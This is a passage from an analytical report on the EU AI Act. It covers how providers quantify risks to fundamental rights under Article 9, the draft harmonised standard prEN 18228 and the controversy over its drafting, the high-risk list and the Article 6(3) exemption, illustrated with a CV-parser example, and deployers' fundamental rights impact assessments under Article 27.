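Here P(E) is the probability of a harmful event E, and s(E) is its severity. The result depends heavily on these inputs. For example, the company might give a wrongful rejection because of disability a severity of 500. The tool might also show recruiters an applicant's age unnecessarily in 20% of decisions, with a severity of 1. Per decision, the wrongful rejections score 0.0001 × 500 = 0.05 and the disclosures score 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If the company acts on any hazard that scores above 0.1, it will fix the age display but not the discrimination. If it instead gave the rejections a severity of 1,500, which the Act supports no less than 500, they would score 0.15 and it would have to act on both.

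The example also shows that expected risk can treat a very grave harm as minor if it is rare enough, which Gasiola and colleagues call its blind spot. Their second reading, severity-first, avoids this. The assessor ranks harms by severity, sets a cut-off, and estimates probabilities only for harms above it. With a cut-off of 100, the company would investigate the wrongful rejections and set the age display aside. If it started with probability, it would investigate the age display and set the wrongful rejections aside.

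The third reading is a balancing analysis, which weighs the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, the risk reduction from a measure, and the measure's cost to providers, deployers and regulators. A measure is justified if it reduces risk enough to warrant its cost. Having a recruiter recheck the 1,000 decisions about applicants with a disability, at ten minutes each, would take about 170 hours a year and might prevent most of the ten wrongful rejections. Few people would call that excessive, but rechecking all 100,000 decisions would take nearly 17,000 hours.

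Gasiola and colleagues think the Act combines balancing with a severity-first approach. They point to the ban on police use of live facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places. The ban has exceptions, but otherwise applies even when harm is unlikely. They also cite the ban on inferring emotions at work, which exempts medical and safety uses because the purpose can justify the intrusion.

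These examples explain how the legislators sorted systems into risk levels, but they are weaker evidence about Article 9. When the legislators wrote the bans, they weighed other people's interests against each other, whereas a provider would be weighing applicants' rights against its own costs. Article 9(5) also requires the provider to reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible, which is a stricter test than whether a change is worth the money. The word "reasonably" in Article 9(3) leaves some room for cost, though it is unclear how much.

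A severity-first approach is the better starting point for a provider because it directs attention to the gravest harms before anyone has to guess a probability. But it must also account for small harms that add up. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but thousands of posts may do real damage. A provider that assessed each post separately would miss this combined harm.

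### Risk hacking

This freedom of method helps a company that wants a low score. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing the interpretation that suits the provider or deployer, which need not involve any false statement. The hiring tool's maker could report the probability per decision, run few tests so that it finds few errors, treat an absence of observed harm as a probability of zero, and pick a severity scale on which discrimination scores in the middle. Each choice would be defensible, but together they could keep ten wrongful rejections a year out of the file.

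The paper's main concern is classification, where a low risk score can take a system out of the high-risk category. Under Article 9, a low score has a smaller benefit, which is that the company needs fewer countermeasures. The paper gives no example of a company understating its risk for these reasons, and one under Article 9 would have been hard to find before the duty applied. Its argument rests on incentives, which are clear when the same firm chooses the method, applies it and benefits from the result.

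An authority could make this harder by asking for the reasoning behind the figures, including which event the provider measured, how many tests it ran on the groups most at risk, and whether the conclusion holds under a more cautious estimate. These questions are easy to ask, but only an authority with some statistical expertise could judge the answers.

### Can a right be weighed against a probability?

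Some lawyers object to the whole exercise, even when a company carries it out honestly. Gasiola and colleagues discuss the view that measuring the value of a fundamental right is a contradiction in terms, citing a 2022 article on data protection law by Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, among other sources. They also attribute to Yeung and Bygrave the idea that rights are moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. If so, violating a right is not acceptable just because it happens rarely. An employer that discriminates against one applicant in 10,000 has still violated that applicant's rights, and treating the other 9,999 fairly is no defence.

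Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos give the main reply in a 2025 article on the severity of impacts on rights. Courts already measure how serious an interference with a right is, because they must do so to decide whether it is proportionate. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), for example, the EU's Court of Justice allowed states to require the general storage of everyone's phone and internet traffic data only against a serious threat to national security. It allowed the general storage of internet addresses to fight serious crime, and of users' basic identity data to fight crime in general. The court thus distinguished three levels of severity without using numbers.

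The reply works for severity but barely addresses probability. The judges were ranking interferences that a law was certain to cause, and they did not excuse a grave one for being unlikely. Gasiola and colleagues say that Malgieri and Santos themselves treat probability as secondary, and cite the pair's article among those that question quantification.

Still, a provider cannot avoid probabilities, even for rights that allow no exceptions. Article 19 of the Charter forbids removing anyone to a state where there is a "serious risk" of torture, so applying the right requires an estimate of what may happen. Officials who assess asylum claims, and the systems that help them, will sometimes get this estimate wrong. A rule that accepted no chance of error would stop both from working. Yeung and Bygrave's view is strongest against a provider that knows of a violation and accepts it because it is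 rare, and much weaker against one that uses probabilities to decide where to look first and how much to test.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a qualitative method instead. The assessor describes how people might use a system, moving from a broad setting such as law enforcement to specific uses such as facial recognition. For each use, the assessor asks which legal duties the system might break and which rights it would promote or set back, and resolves conflicts between rights through proportionality. The conclusions are "defeasible", meaning they stand until a new fact or a stronger argument overturns them.

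This is closer to how a court reasons, and it makes the value judgments visible. But the hiring tool's maker would not learn from it how many applications to test or when to stop improving the tool. The paper leaves the formal model, and the algorithms to implement it, to future work.

### What the draft standard settles

The Act leaves much of this to harmonised standards, which give a provider that follows them a presumption of conformity. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023 and issued a new request in 2025 to match the final law. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the standards.

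ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, was the obvious candidate for meeting the Act's requirement for a quality-management system. The European Commission judged it unsuitable, partly because its concept of risk differs fundamentally from the Act's, as the Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. For risk management, the committee wrote a new draft European standard, prEN 18228, which expressly excludes managing the risks that an organisation itself faces.

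The May 2026 draft previewed in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* takes its definition of harm from an international guide on product safety and adds "interference" with fundamental rights. An interference does not require loss or injury. Reading someone's private information without consent is an interference even if nothing else follows and the person never finds out.

This definition is generous to the people affected, but it makes the formula in Article 3(2) even harder to apply. In the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, processing personal data is already an interference with the right to data protection. If the drafters mean "interference" in the same sense, the hiring tool causes "harm" every time it reads a CV, and the probability of harm is 1. The provider then has to decide how severe the interference is and whether there is a good enough reason for it. This is the proportionality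 test in Article 52(1) of the Charter, applied by the provider instead of a judge.

The drafters also take positions on several other disputed points. They state that severity need not be a number. They separate absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which allow interference under certain conditions. They let providers consider how affected people perceive an interference, but do not treat those perceptions as decisive. They also distinguish rights that private parties have a special legal responsibility to protect from rights that bind only states. Providers should still consider the rights that bind only states, since Article 9 covers fundamental rights in general and many high-risk systems are for public authorities.

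The draft requires providers to establish "objective criteria" for acceptable risk but does not answer the central question of how much risk is acceptable. It defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on "the current values of society". Two providers could follow the same procedure, and one might decide that society accepts ten wrongful rejections per 100,000 decisions while the other decides that it accepts one. The draft contains no figure that would show either provider to be wrong.

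One argument for leaving the acceptable level of risk open is that the standard has to cover exam software, credit scoring and border control, and no single figure would suit them all. Another is that product-safety standards for medical devices also leave acceptability to the manufacturer. But a medical manufacturer can usually compare its device with clinical results and the record of similar products, while providers of hiring tools have little comparable evidence about rights. The draft has an annex with guidance on setting criteria for interferences with rights. It takes up about five of the 71 pages and is "informative", which in standards means that it adds no requirements.

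The draft provides for a risk-management policy, a plan, a test plan and a file of records, so an inspector could check whether the provider set its criteria before testing, carried out the tests, and obtained results that met the criteria. The inspector would find it much harder to show that the criteria were too lax. The presumption of conformity makes this problem more serious, because the provider could show that it had correctly followed a recognised standard.

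The Commission may see this as a defect when it reviews the final text. Under its checklist, harmonised standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices, include tests that others can reproduce, and set requirements for the product, not for the company's competence or resources. The draft has whole clauses on management responsibilities and staff competence, and its acceptability criteria depend on the provider. But Article 9 itself describes a process, and the committee would have to invent much of the content to turn it entirely into product specifications.

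### A standard that is still a draft

The risk-management standard will not be ready before 2027, and its forecast publication date is 30 March of that year. The committee finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The draft went out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry, on 7 May 2026, almost fifteen months after the due date that iTeh Standards lists. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), took comments until 9 July. Germany's standards body, DIN, published a bilingual edition in September, and its *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November as the closing date for comments.

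That would leave eight months before the duties for hiring tools and other listed uses begin. In that time the Commission would have to assess the standard and publish its reference in the Official Journal, because the standard gives no presumption of conformity until the reference is published. Providers would then need to build the process into products that may already be finished. The standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along. Voting on it closed in June 2026, but iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists it as not harmonised.

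In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure, which they call temporary, to publish AI standards sooner. If a draft gets a positive result in the enquiry, they can publish it without a formal vote. JTC 21 is then to start work immediately on the next version, which will address the comments from the enquiry. This could save months, but the first published version would still contain the faults identified in the enquiry.

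Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" instead, which also create a presumption of conformity. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance to fill the gaps, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance would not create the same presumption, but it would be free to read, whereas the German edition of the draft standard costs €173.40 or more.

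### Private committees and questions of value

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that private standards bodies would decide what the Act's requirements mean. This is only partly true of the risk-management draft. The committee has left each provider to decide what risk is acceptable. But it has taken positions on what counts as an interference, whose perceptions matter and which groups are vulnerable, questions that courts and legislatures normally answer.

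In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, brought the issue to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints against EU institutions. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), a case about toy standards, it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to harmonised standards. The group argued that the drafting of these standards should therefore be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working papers, and ensure a better balance on a committee that it considered dominated by a few large companies.

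The European Commission answered that standard-setting is a private, market-driven activity based on consensus, and that it may not interfere with the technical content. It described safeguards at each stage instead:

- Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and flag problems early, but do not vote or draft.
- About a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, and the Commission will assess the final texts before it publishes any reference.
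- Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.
- After publication, a member state or the European Parliament can object formally, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.
- Organisations for small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers take part with EU funding. The small-business organisation chairs the working group that is responsible for the risk-management draft.

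The Commission's own review is the strongest of these, because it happens before the standard has legal effect and the Commission can refuse the text. The February 2025 exercise found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The formal objection is weaker, because it comes only after publication and leaves the decision to the institution that approved the standard. The enquiry is much weaker if the committee takes the fast route and keeps the comments for a later version.

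The two sides disagree about the committee's makeup. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. But it admits that it has no official statistics, and the membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and the campaign group wanted to know whether they did.

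Unions that sit on a committee may also have little influence over it. In a presentation at a January 2026 seminar, published by CEN and CENELEC (2026), ETUC complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. The national bodies hold the votes, and the unions do not have 34 experts to send one to each. ETUC described the unions' right to give an opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". The Commission argues that translating law into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the result. That is a fair reason to have engineers write the clauses on testing. It is less persuasive for a clause on which interferences with jobseekers' rights society accepts, because software companies have no special expertise in that subject.

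The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, wants a firmer boundary between standards and regulation. Its *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* says standards must remain technical tools and not regulate workers' rights or working conditions. The aim is understandable, but a standard for managing the risks of hiring software can hardly avoid workers' rights. It could leave the limits to legislation, but the Act does not set them.

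The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration. She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether private committees should decide such questions.

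It is also legally unsettled whether the public has a right to see the documents used in drafting standards. In an earlier letter about the case, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho observed that the Court had ruled only on finished standards, not on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission maintains that drafts and working papers are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In a January 2025 letter, it had already told the campaign group that anyone interested could apply to take part through a national standards body and read the documents that way (European Commission, 2025). A jobseekers' association that did so would be bound by the committee's code of conduct, which restricts what participants may reveal about who said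 what.

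## The high-risk list and its exemption

Article 9 requires a provider to manage risks only if its system is high-risk. The legislators decided which uses of AI, such as hiring, could seriously harm people's safety or rights, and listed them in Annex III. The annex includes "recruitment or selection", so the maker of a hiring tool can classify it without working out how seriously it might affect someone's freedom to choose an occupation. However, Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, and providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify.

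### Eight areas and a closed list

Annex III has eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential services and benefits; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed in each area are high-risk. Under essential services, for example, the annex includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance. A provider whose system sets car premiums has no high-risk duties, even if it charges people more for living in a mainly immigrant district.

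The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list without a new law, but only within the eight areas and only if the use is at least as risky as those already listed. Article 7 sets out eleven criteria that the Commission must consider. They include the system's purpose, how widely it is used, what data it processes, how autonomously it acts and what harm people have already reported. The Commission must also consider how far the harm could spread, whether people can opt out, the imbalance of power between the deployer and the people affected, and whether the result is easy to reverse. The remaining criteria are the system's benefits and the protection that other EU law already gives.

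The law requires drivers to have car insurance, so they cannot opt out, which would count in favour of adding it to the high-risk list. EU law already bans racial discrimination in services, which would count against adding it. Article 7 sets no weights for these factors, so the Commission would face much the same difficulty as a provider does under Article 9. But the Commission would settle the question once for everybody and, unlike a provider, has no product to sell.

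To take a use off the list, the Commission must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. It must review the list every year.

Even a closed list leaves many providers unsure. In 2023 the Munich organisation appliedAI tried to classify more than 100 AI systems that companies use, working from a draft of the Act that did not yet contain the exemption. FRA reports that appliedAI rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%.

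The Act therefore required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, gives the end of the year as the expected date for the final version, which had not appeared by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret Article 6.

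Some of the distinctions in the draft are subtle. An app that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is outside the list if the jobseeker controls it and nobody else sees the results, but a tool that ranks them on behalf of an employment agency is on the list. The Commission reasons that the app works outside the recruitment process, whereas the agency's tool affects which jobs its caseworkers show people. This is partly convincing, but a biased app could steer women towards lower-paid work just as a biased agency could.

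Classification also depends on the provider's description of what the system is for. In its draft, the European Commission tries to stop providers from exploiting this. A clause in the terms of service that rules out hiring would not help a provider whose advertisements show recruiters using the product. If a provider presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the assistant as high-risk too. This is a bold reading, because failing to mention hiring does not obviously make it an intended purpose.

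### Four ways off the list

The Council first proposed the exemption. In its final version, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". That test alone would have left the provider to decide whether its system is high-risk. Article 6(3) narrows the exemption by requiring a system to meet at least one of four conditions. The examples below follow the Commission's draft.

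| Condition | A tool that could qualify | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) It performs a narrow procedural task | Software that schedules job interviews | It scores applications or labels them "useful" and "less useful" |
| (b) It improves the result of a completed human activity | Software that flags contradictions in a finished report | It offers a substantially different conclusion |
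| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | A statistical audit of anonymised hiring decisions | It replaces or influences a decision without proper human review |
| (d) It prepares for an assessment | Software that finds the legal rules relevant to a benefits claim | It recommends how to decide the claim |

Condition (c) allows software the largest role. A school could use a program to detect that a teacher has graded one pupil more harshly than the teacher's past grades would suggest. The program may flag and explain the discrepancy, but may not derive its own criteria from the old grades and propose a new grade. A person must then properly review the case, including everything the teacher took into account.

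The European Commission treats the four conditions as a complete test, so a provider that meets one of them does not have to show separately that the risk is insignificant, and some risk may remain. But the Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly and in light of the phrase "materially influencing", which it takes to mean affecting the substance of a decision and thereby its outcome.

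A provider may find that hard to predict. Suppose a program sorts 500 job applications by arrival date, and the recruiter reads only the first 50 and hires one of those applicants. The sorting looks purely procedural and the program has evaluated nobody, but the order still determined which applicants had a chance.

Telling recruiters to check a hiring system's results does not by itself exempt the system, because the Commission sees human oversight as something that high-risk systems need anyway. A provider also cannot split the system into small modules and exempt each one. If the modules' joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, the Commission treats them as one system, and it would apply the same rule to AI agents that work together. The law firm Freshfields describes a limited remaining exception for components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute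 to the high-risk purpose.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. The Act defines profiling as data protection law does, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using their age to predict how long they will stay in a job is.

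### One CV tool in three versions

Consider a company that sells three versions of a CV parser, a program that extracts information from job applications.

The basic version of the parser copies each applicant's education and work history into a standard form. It does not profile anyone, because it copies facts without evaluating them. The Commission would exempt it, although the draft is inconsistent about which condition applies. In one passage, converting file formats is a preparatory task under condition (d), while in another, changing the format of data is a narrow procedural task under condition (a). In an example about organising CVs in a searchable database, the Commission calls the work a narrow procedural task but cites condition (d). Either condition would exempt the parser, but the provider has to document which one it relies on.

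It can still do harm. If it does not recognise a Syrian university and leaves the education field blank, a recruiter who searches the database for graduates will not see that applicant. FRA warns more generally that errors and biases in preparatory tasks that select or categorise information can affect the decision that follows. An exempt provider has no duty under the Act to test for such errors.

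The second version also flags missing documents. In its draft, the European Commission suggests that software could be exempt if it detects incomplete forms so that an office can return them to applicants for correction. By the same reasoning, the parser should qualify if applicants get a chance to send the missing documents. If it drops incomplete applications, it is filtering candidates and becomes high-risk.

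What the program counts as missing also matters. A missing year in someone's work history invites a judgement about the person, whereas an absent certificate is a fact about the file. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a background-checking tool that alerts employers to "unexplained employment gaps". That tool also produces risk scores, so it is unclear from this example whether flagging gaps alone would make a system high-risk.

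The third version ranks the candidates. It is high-risk, and none of the four conditions can exempt it, because scoring people's suitability for a job is profiling. The recruiter can ignore the ranking, but that makes no difference, because a tool only has to "appreciably" influence the decision to count as evaluating candidates.

The hardest cases fall between the first version and the third. The Commission exempts the searchable CV database, but considers tools high-risk if they search CVs against a recruiter's criteria and produce a shortlist. Most search functions return results in some order. If the company adds a "best match first" button to its exempt database, it has probably built a ranking tool.

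### What an exempt provider still has to do

Before selling an exempt system, the provider must write down its assessment. The Commission expects the assessment to explain what the system is for, why it falls within Annex III, which condition for exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. The provider must show the assessment to a market surveillance authority on request.

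It must also register itself and the system in the EU database. The Digital Omnibus removed the provider's reasons from the public entry, as the text marked up by Osborne Clarke shows, so an employer thinking of buying the CV parser can see that the company has claimed the exemption but must ask the company why. In law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, only the Commission and designated national authorities can see the entries, as FRA points out.

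The provider's decision also removes duties from its customers. The high-risk rules do not require an employer that uses an exempt tool to assign a competent person to oversee it or to tell candidates about it. Data protection and non-discrimination law still apply, but a rejected candidate who does not know about the tool is unlikely to rely on either.

A market surveillance authority that doubts the classification can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk requirements. It can also fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid those requirements. The classification is easy to check when the software prints a score next to each name, but much harder when it depends on "material influence", because the authority would have to study how recruiters behave and a provider engaged in risk hacking could point to a plausible written argument.

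### How providers and users classified their own systems

The best evidence on how people apply these rules comes from 38 interviews that FRA published in December 2025. They covered AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The systems included one that assesses asylum seekers' language to determine their origin, one that tests young children's reading, and one that estimates whether a complaint to the police is false. FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public in focus groups and interviews.

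FRA had chosen systems that seemed potentially high-risk. Some interviewees agreed, some disagreed, and many were unsure. In some cases, interviewees discussing the same system classified it differently.

Several gave reasons that have no basis in the Act. One said a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another said safeguards had already ruled out any risk. Some cited a person's ability to override the result. The provider of the reading test thought the test performed a narrow procedural task, as a small part of a larger system. Two people working on a tool that transcribes and summarises conversations with benefit claimants were more cautious, and considered it high-risk because it would contribute to decisions.

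Some interviewees doubted that their product was an AI system. If it was not, the Act would not apply to it. One provider in the employment sector said its product was not AI because it used no deep learning, but added that even such a simple system threatened fundamental rights. Another feared that firms would switch to regression, a simpler statistical method, and say that they "do not do AI". FRA therefore wants authorities to interpret the definition of AI broadly as well.

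The exemption requires people to judge whether a system endangers rights, but none of these providers or deployers had a structured way to do so. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Interviewees knew more about discrimination than those in FRA's 2020 study, but this had not necessarily led to better assessments. They relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks. One interviewee, describing a tool that supports social insurance decisions, wondered whether a caseworker who just presses the button to accept the suggestion has really decided anything.

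The sample is too small to show how common misclassification is, and FRA mostly writes "some" or "a few" without giving numbers. To protect the interviewees, it does not identify the systems or explain in detail how they work, so outsiders cannot check who was right. FRA also notes that people may have disagreed about a system because they knew different amounts about it or about the Act.

The most important limitation of the interviews is their timing. The fieldwork ended more than a year before the draft guidelines came out, and many interviewees were waiting for guidance. The draft would correct several of their answers. In it, the Commission says human oversight is not enough for an exemption, and neither is being a small part of a larger process if the whole process influences decisions about individuals. The interviews therefore show how people read the Act without guidance, but not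 how many will still misread it once the high-risk duties apply.

### How narrow should the exemption be?

FRA wants the exemption read clearly and narrowly, because tools that seem merely supportive can still change the outcome. It gives the example of language assessment software in asylum cases, which a provider might call preparatory because an official makes the decision. But if the software is wrong about where someone comes from and the official does not notice, that person may lose protection. An expert FRA interviewed said an error in such a system could also make a truthful applicant seem not credible.

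The agency also asks the Commission and national authorities to monitor how providers use the exemption, particularly where database entries are secret. If providers interpret a condition too generously, the Commission should consider deleting it. Article 6(7) lets it do so when it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that this is necessary to maintain protection.

But Annex III also covers a lot of harmless software. The Commission's examples of exempt systems include a program that emails candidates to confirm that their application has arrived and one that checks with a bar association whether a lawyer is a member. Without the exemption, the makers of both would need a risk-management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. That would be expensive for a small firm and protect almost nobody. Market surveillance authorities would also have more files to read, which would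 leave them less time for the tools that rank people.

A general exemption, provided that it stays narrow, is more practical than a more precise list that excludes harmless uses by name, such as interview scheduling and confirmation emails. To write such a list, the legislators would have had to think of every harmless use in advance, and software changes faster than annexes do.

A narrow reading has drawbacks too, and the strict rule on profiling can work against the people it is meant to protect. An employer may want to know whether one of its interviewers keeps marking women down. In the Commission's draft, a tool that audits anonymised hiring decisions is exempt, but a tool that also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics profiles them and is high-risk. The anonymised audit could show that the company has a problem but not who is causing it. The employer can still use the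 second tool, but its maker must meet the full high-risk requirements, and some makers may decide not to offer it.

On balance, FRA has the stronger position on tools that evaluate people, and the Commission has largely adopted it. The profiling rule keeps nearly all such tools in the high-risk category, regardless of how their makers assess the four conditions. But it does not address errors like the parser losing a foreign degree. A short duty to test exempt tools on unusual CVs would help more with those errors than an even narrower exemption, and would cost far less than full high-risk compliance.

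## The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before first using a high-risk system, certain deployers must assess how it may affect people's fundamental rights. They do not need to do this if the provider has taken the system off the high-risk list. The duty applies from 2 December 2027. Several organisations have already published methods for the assessment, and in November 2026 the AI Office opened a draft of the official questionnaire for comment.

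### Who must assess, and what they must write down

Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, public bodies must assess how each high-risk system they use from the Annex III list could affect fundamental rights, except those for critical infrastructure. The same rule applies to private companies that provide public services, such as education, healthcare, social services or housing. Other private companies must do this assessment only if they use AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

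The duty does not cover AI in regulated products. A public hospital must assess a system that triages emergency patients, but it does not have to assess one that reads X-rays and is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

According to Recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), the grace period for systems already on the market also covers later units of the same type and model. A bank that installs such a unit in 2029 therefore seems to avoid the assessment.

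Article 27(1) lists six elements that the assessment must contain:

1. the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose
2. how long and how often it intends to use the system
3. the categories of people and groups that this use is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the information from the provider
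5. how the deployer will put human oversight into practice
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures

The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, or rely on one the provider has made. It must update the information if it considers that any of the six elements has changed.

The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed questionnaire. For a bank, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The 2024 text of Article 27 allows one exception, for systems that an authority has authorised in exceptional circumstances, for instance to protect public security or people's lives. The article does not require the authority to approve the assessment or respond to it.

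### What Article 27 leaves out

The sixth element covers what the deployer does after something has gone wrong. Article 27 doesn't require measures to prevent the harm. It also doesn't require the deployer to explain why it needs the system or whether the benefit justifies the intrusion, although a court would examine both under Article 52(1) of the Charter.

The article also sets no level of risk above which a deployer must not use the system. Parliament's 2023 draft would have barred use if the deployer had no plan to mitigate the risks. Article 26(5) partly fills this gap by requiring a deployer to suspend a high-risk system and inform the authority if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But this gives deployers a reason to understate risks in their assessments, since a frank assessment could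 later show that they knew of a serious risk and used the system anyway.

The Act does not require anyone to publish the full assessment, and a private bank does not have to publish anything. Public authorities must put a summary of the findings in the EU database, except in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

Deployers do not have to consult the people affected. Recital 96 says only that they could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The preprint *Proposing PaFRIA* takes this recital as the starting point for a participatory procedure. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), on the website of the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the narrow scope and minimal procedural safeguards of the duty to carry out an assessment. It calls for active participation and effective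 transparency.

Consultation takes time, and a company may not want to show outsiders its plans. But the people affected can often name a risk that nobody in the organisation would think to test. An advice centre for migrants probably knows that newcomers have trouble getting loans because no local credit agency has a file on them.

Enforcement of the assessment duty is weaker than for most of a deployer's other duties. As adopted in 2024, Article 99(4) provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 26, but doesn't mention Article 27. Penalties for a missing or worthless assessment therefore depend on each member state's own law.

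Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask to see documents if their work requires it. Since the Digital Omnibus, they have to send these requests to the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. An equality body has to suspect something before it makes a request, but this power may be the most useful check on a bank, because an equality body knows what discrimination looks like and a financial supervisor may not.

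### The overlap with data protection

Many deployers will have to write two assessments. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires a data protection impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, and credit scoring usually meets that test.

Under the 2024 wording of Article 27(4), the rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection assessment where that assessment already meets one of the article's obligations. This left unclear whether a deployer needed a second full document or only a supplement. Since the Digital Omnibus, the rights assessment is clearly the main document, and the deployer may copy relevant sections of the data protection assessment into it or refer to them.

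This could improve the result in one respect, because a data protection assessment must examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which Article 27 does not require. The GDPR is also stricter, because Article 36 requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing if the assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce.

In practice, though, data protection assessments tend to include little about other rights. Alessandro Mantelero makes this criticism in a guide for the Commission's research department. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that, according to Mantelero, assessors justify their decisions with categories from data protection law, which hides the reasoning about everything else. A bank might record that it has a lawful basis for processing postcodes without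 ever checking whether they act as a proxy for ethnic origin.

A combined form does not necessarily solve this. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, on the website of a Catalan network for data protection officers, has 64 pages. About forty are for the data protection assessment and the last five are for the rights assessment. The rights part is mostly compact rating tables, so its length is a poor measure of its value, but a compliance officer may be tired by the time they reach it. The form does begin with a good question that Article 27 lacks, which is whether less intrusive methods could achieve the same results.

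### The Catalan model and the Commission's research guide

The best-developed method comes from the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT), which supervises data protection in Catalonia's public sector. APDCAT presented its model to the Catalan parliament on 28 January 2025. Mantelero, of the Politecnico di Torino, led the working group. His article *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* had set out the key elements of such a model a few months before the presentation.

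The assessor describes the system, selects the rights it may affect, and gives each right four ratings on a scale of low, medium, high and very high:

- probability, or how likely the harm is
- exposure, or how many of the people concerned it could reach
- gravity, or how bad it would be
- effort, or how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects

Probability and exposure together give the likelihood of harm, while gravity and effort give its severity. A final table combines likelihood and severity into an overall level for that right. The assessor then chooses measures to reduce the risk and repeats the ratings to find the remaining risk.

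*APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes free software, released by the authority on 7 October 2026, that leads an organisation through this procedure in six steps. The first step records basic facts, such as the system's owner, its version and the AI models in it. The second has six questions about the system, beginning with its objective. The other four steps cover the selection of rights, the ratings, the mitigation and the remaining risk. The user can change earlier answers at any point. At the end, the program produces a report in PDF or Word.

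The software runs entirely on the user's own computer, which makes it easier for organisations to be candid, but the authority never sees their answers. The program cannot check whether an answer of "low" is accurate, and the authority warns that the results depend on the information and judgements the organisation enters.

The Commission's research department published the second method, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), in May 2026. It is meant for researchers who apply for EU funding and carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance. It uses the same four levels and covers the same aspects of harm as the first method, so a bank that used both would largely repeat the same assessment. The assessor gives each right its own level and does not convert the levels into numerical scores or average them across rights. The levels are ranks, which do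 not support such arithmetic. Severity under Article 9 had the same problem.

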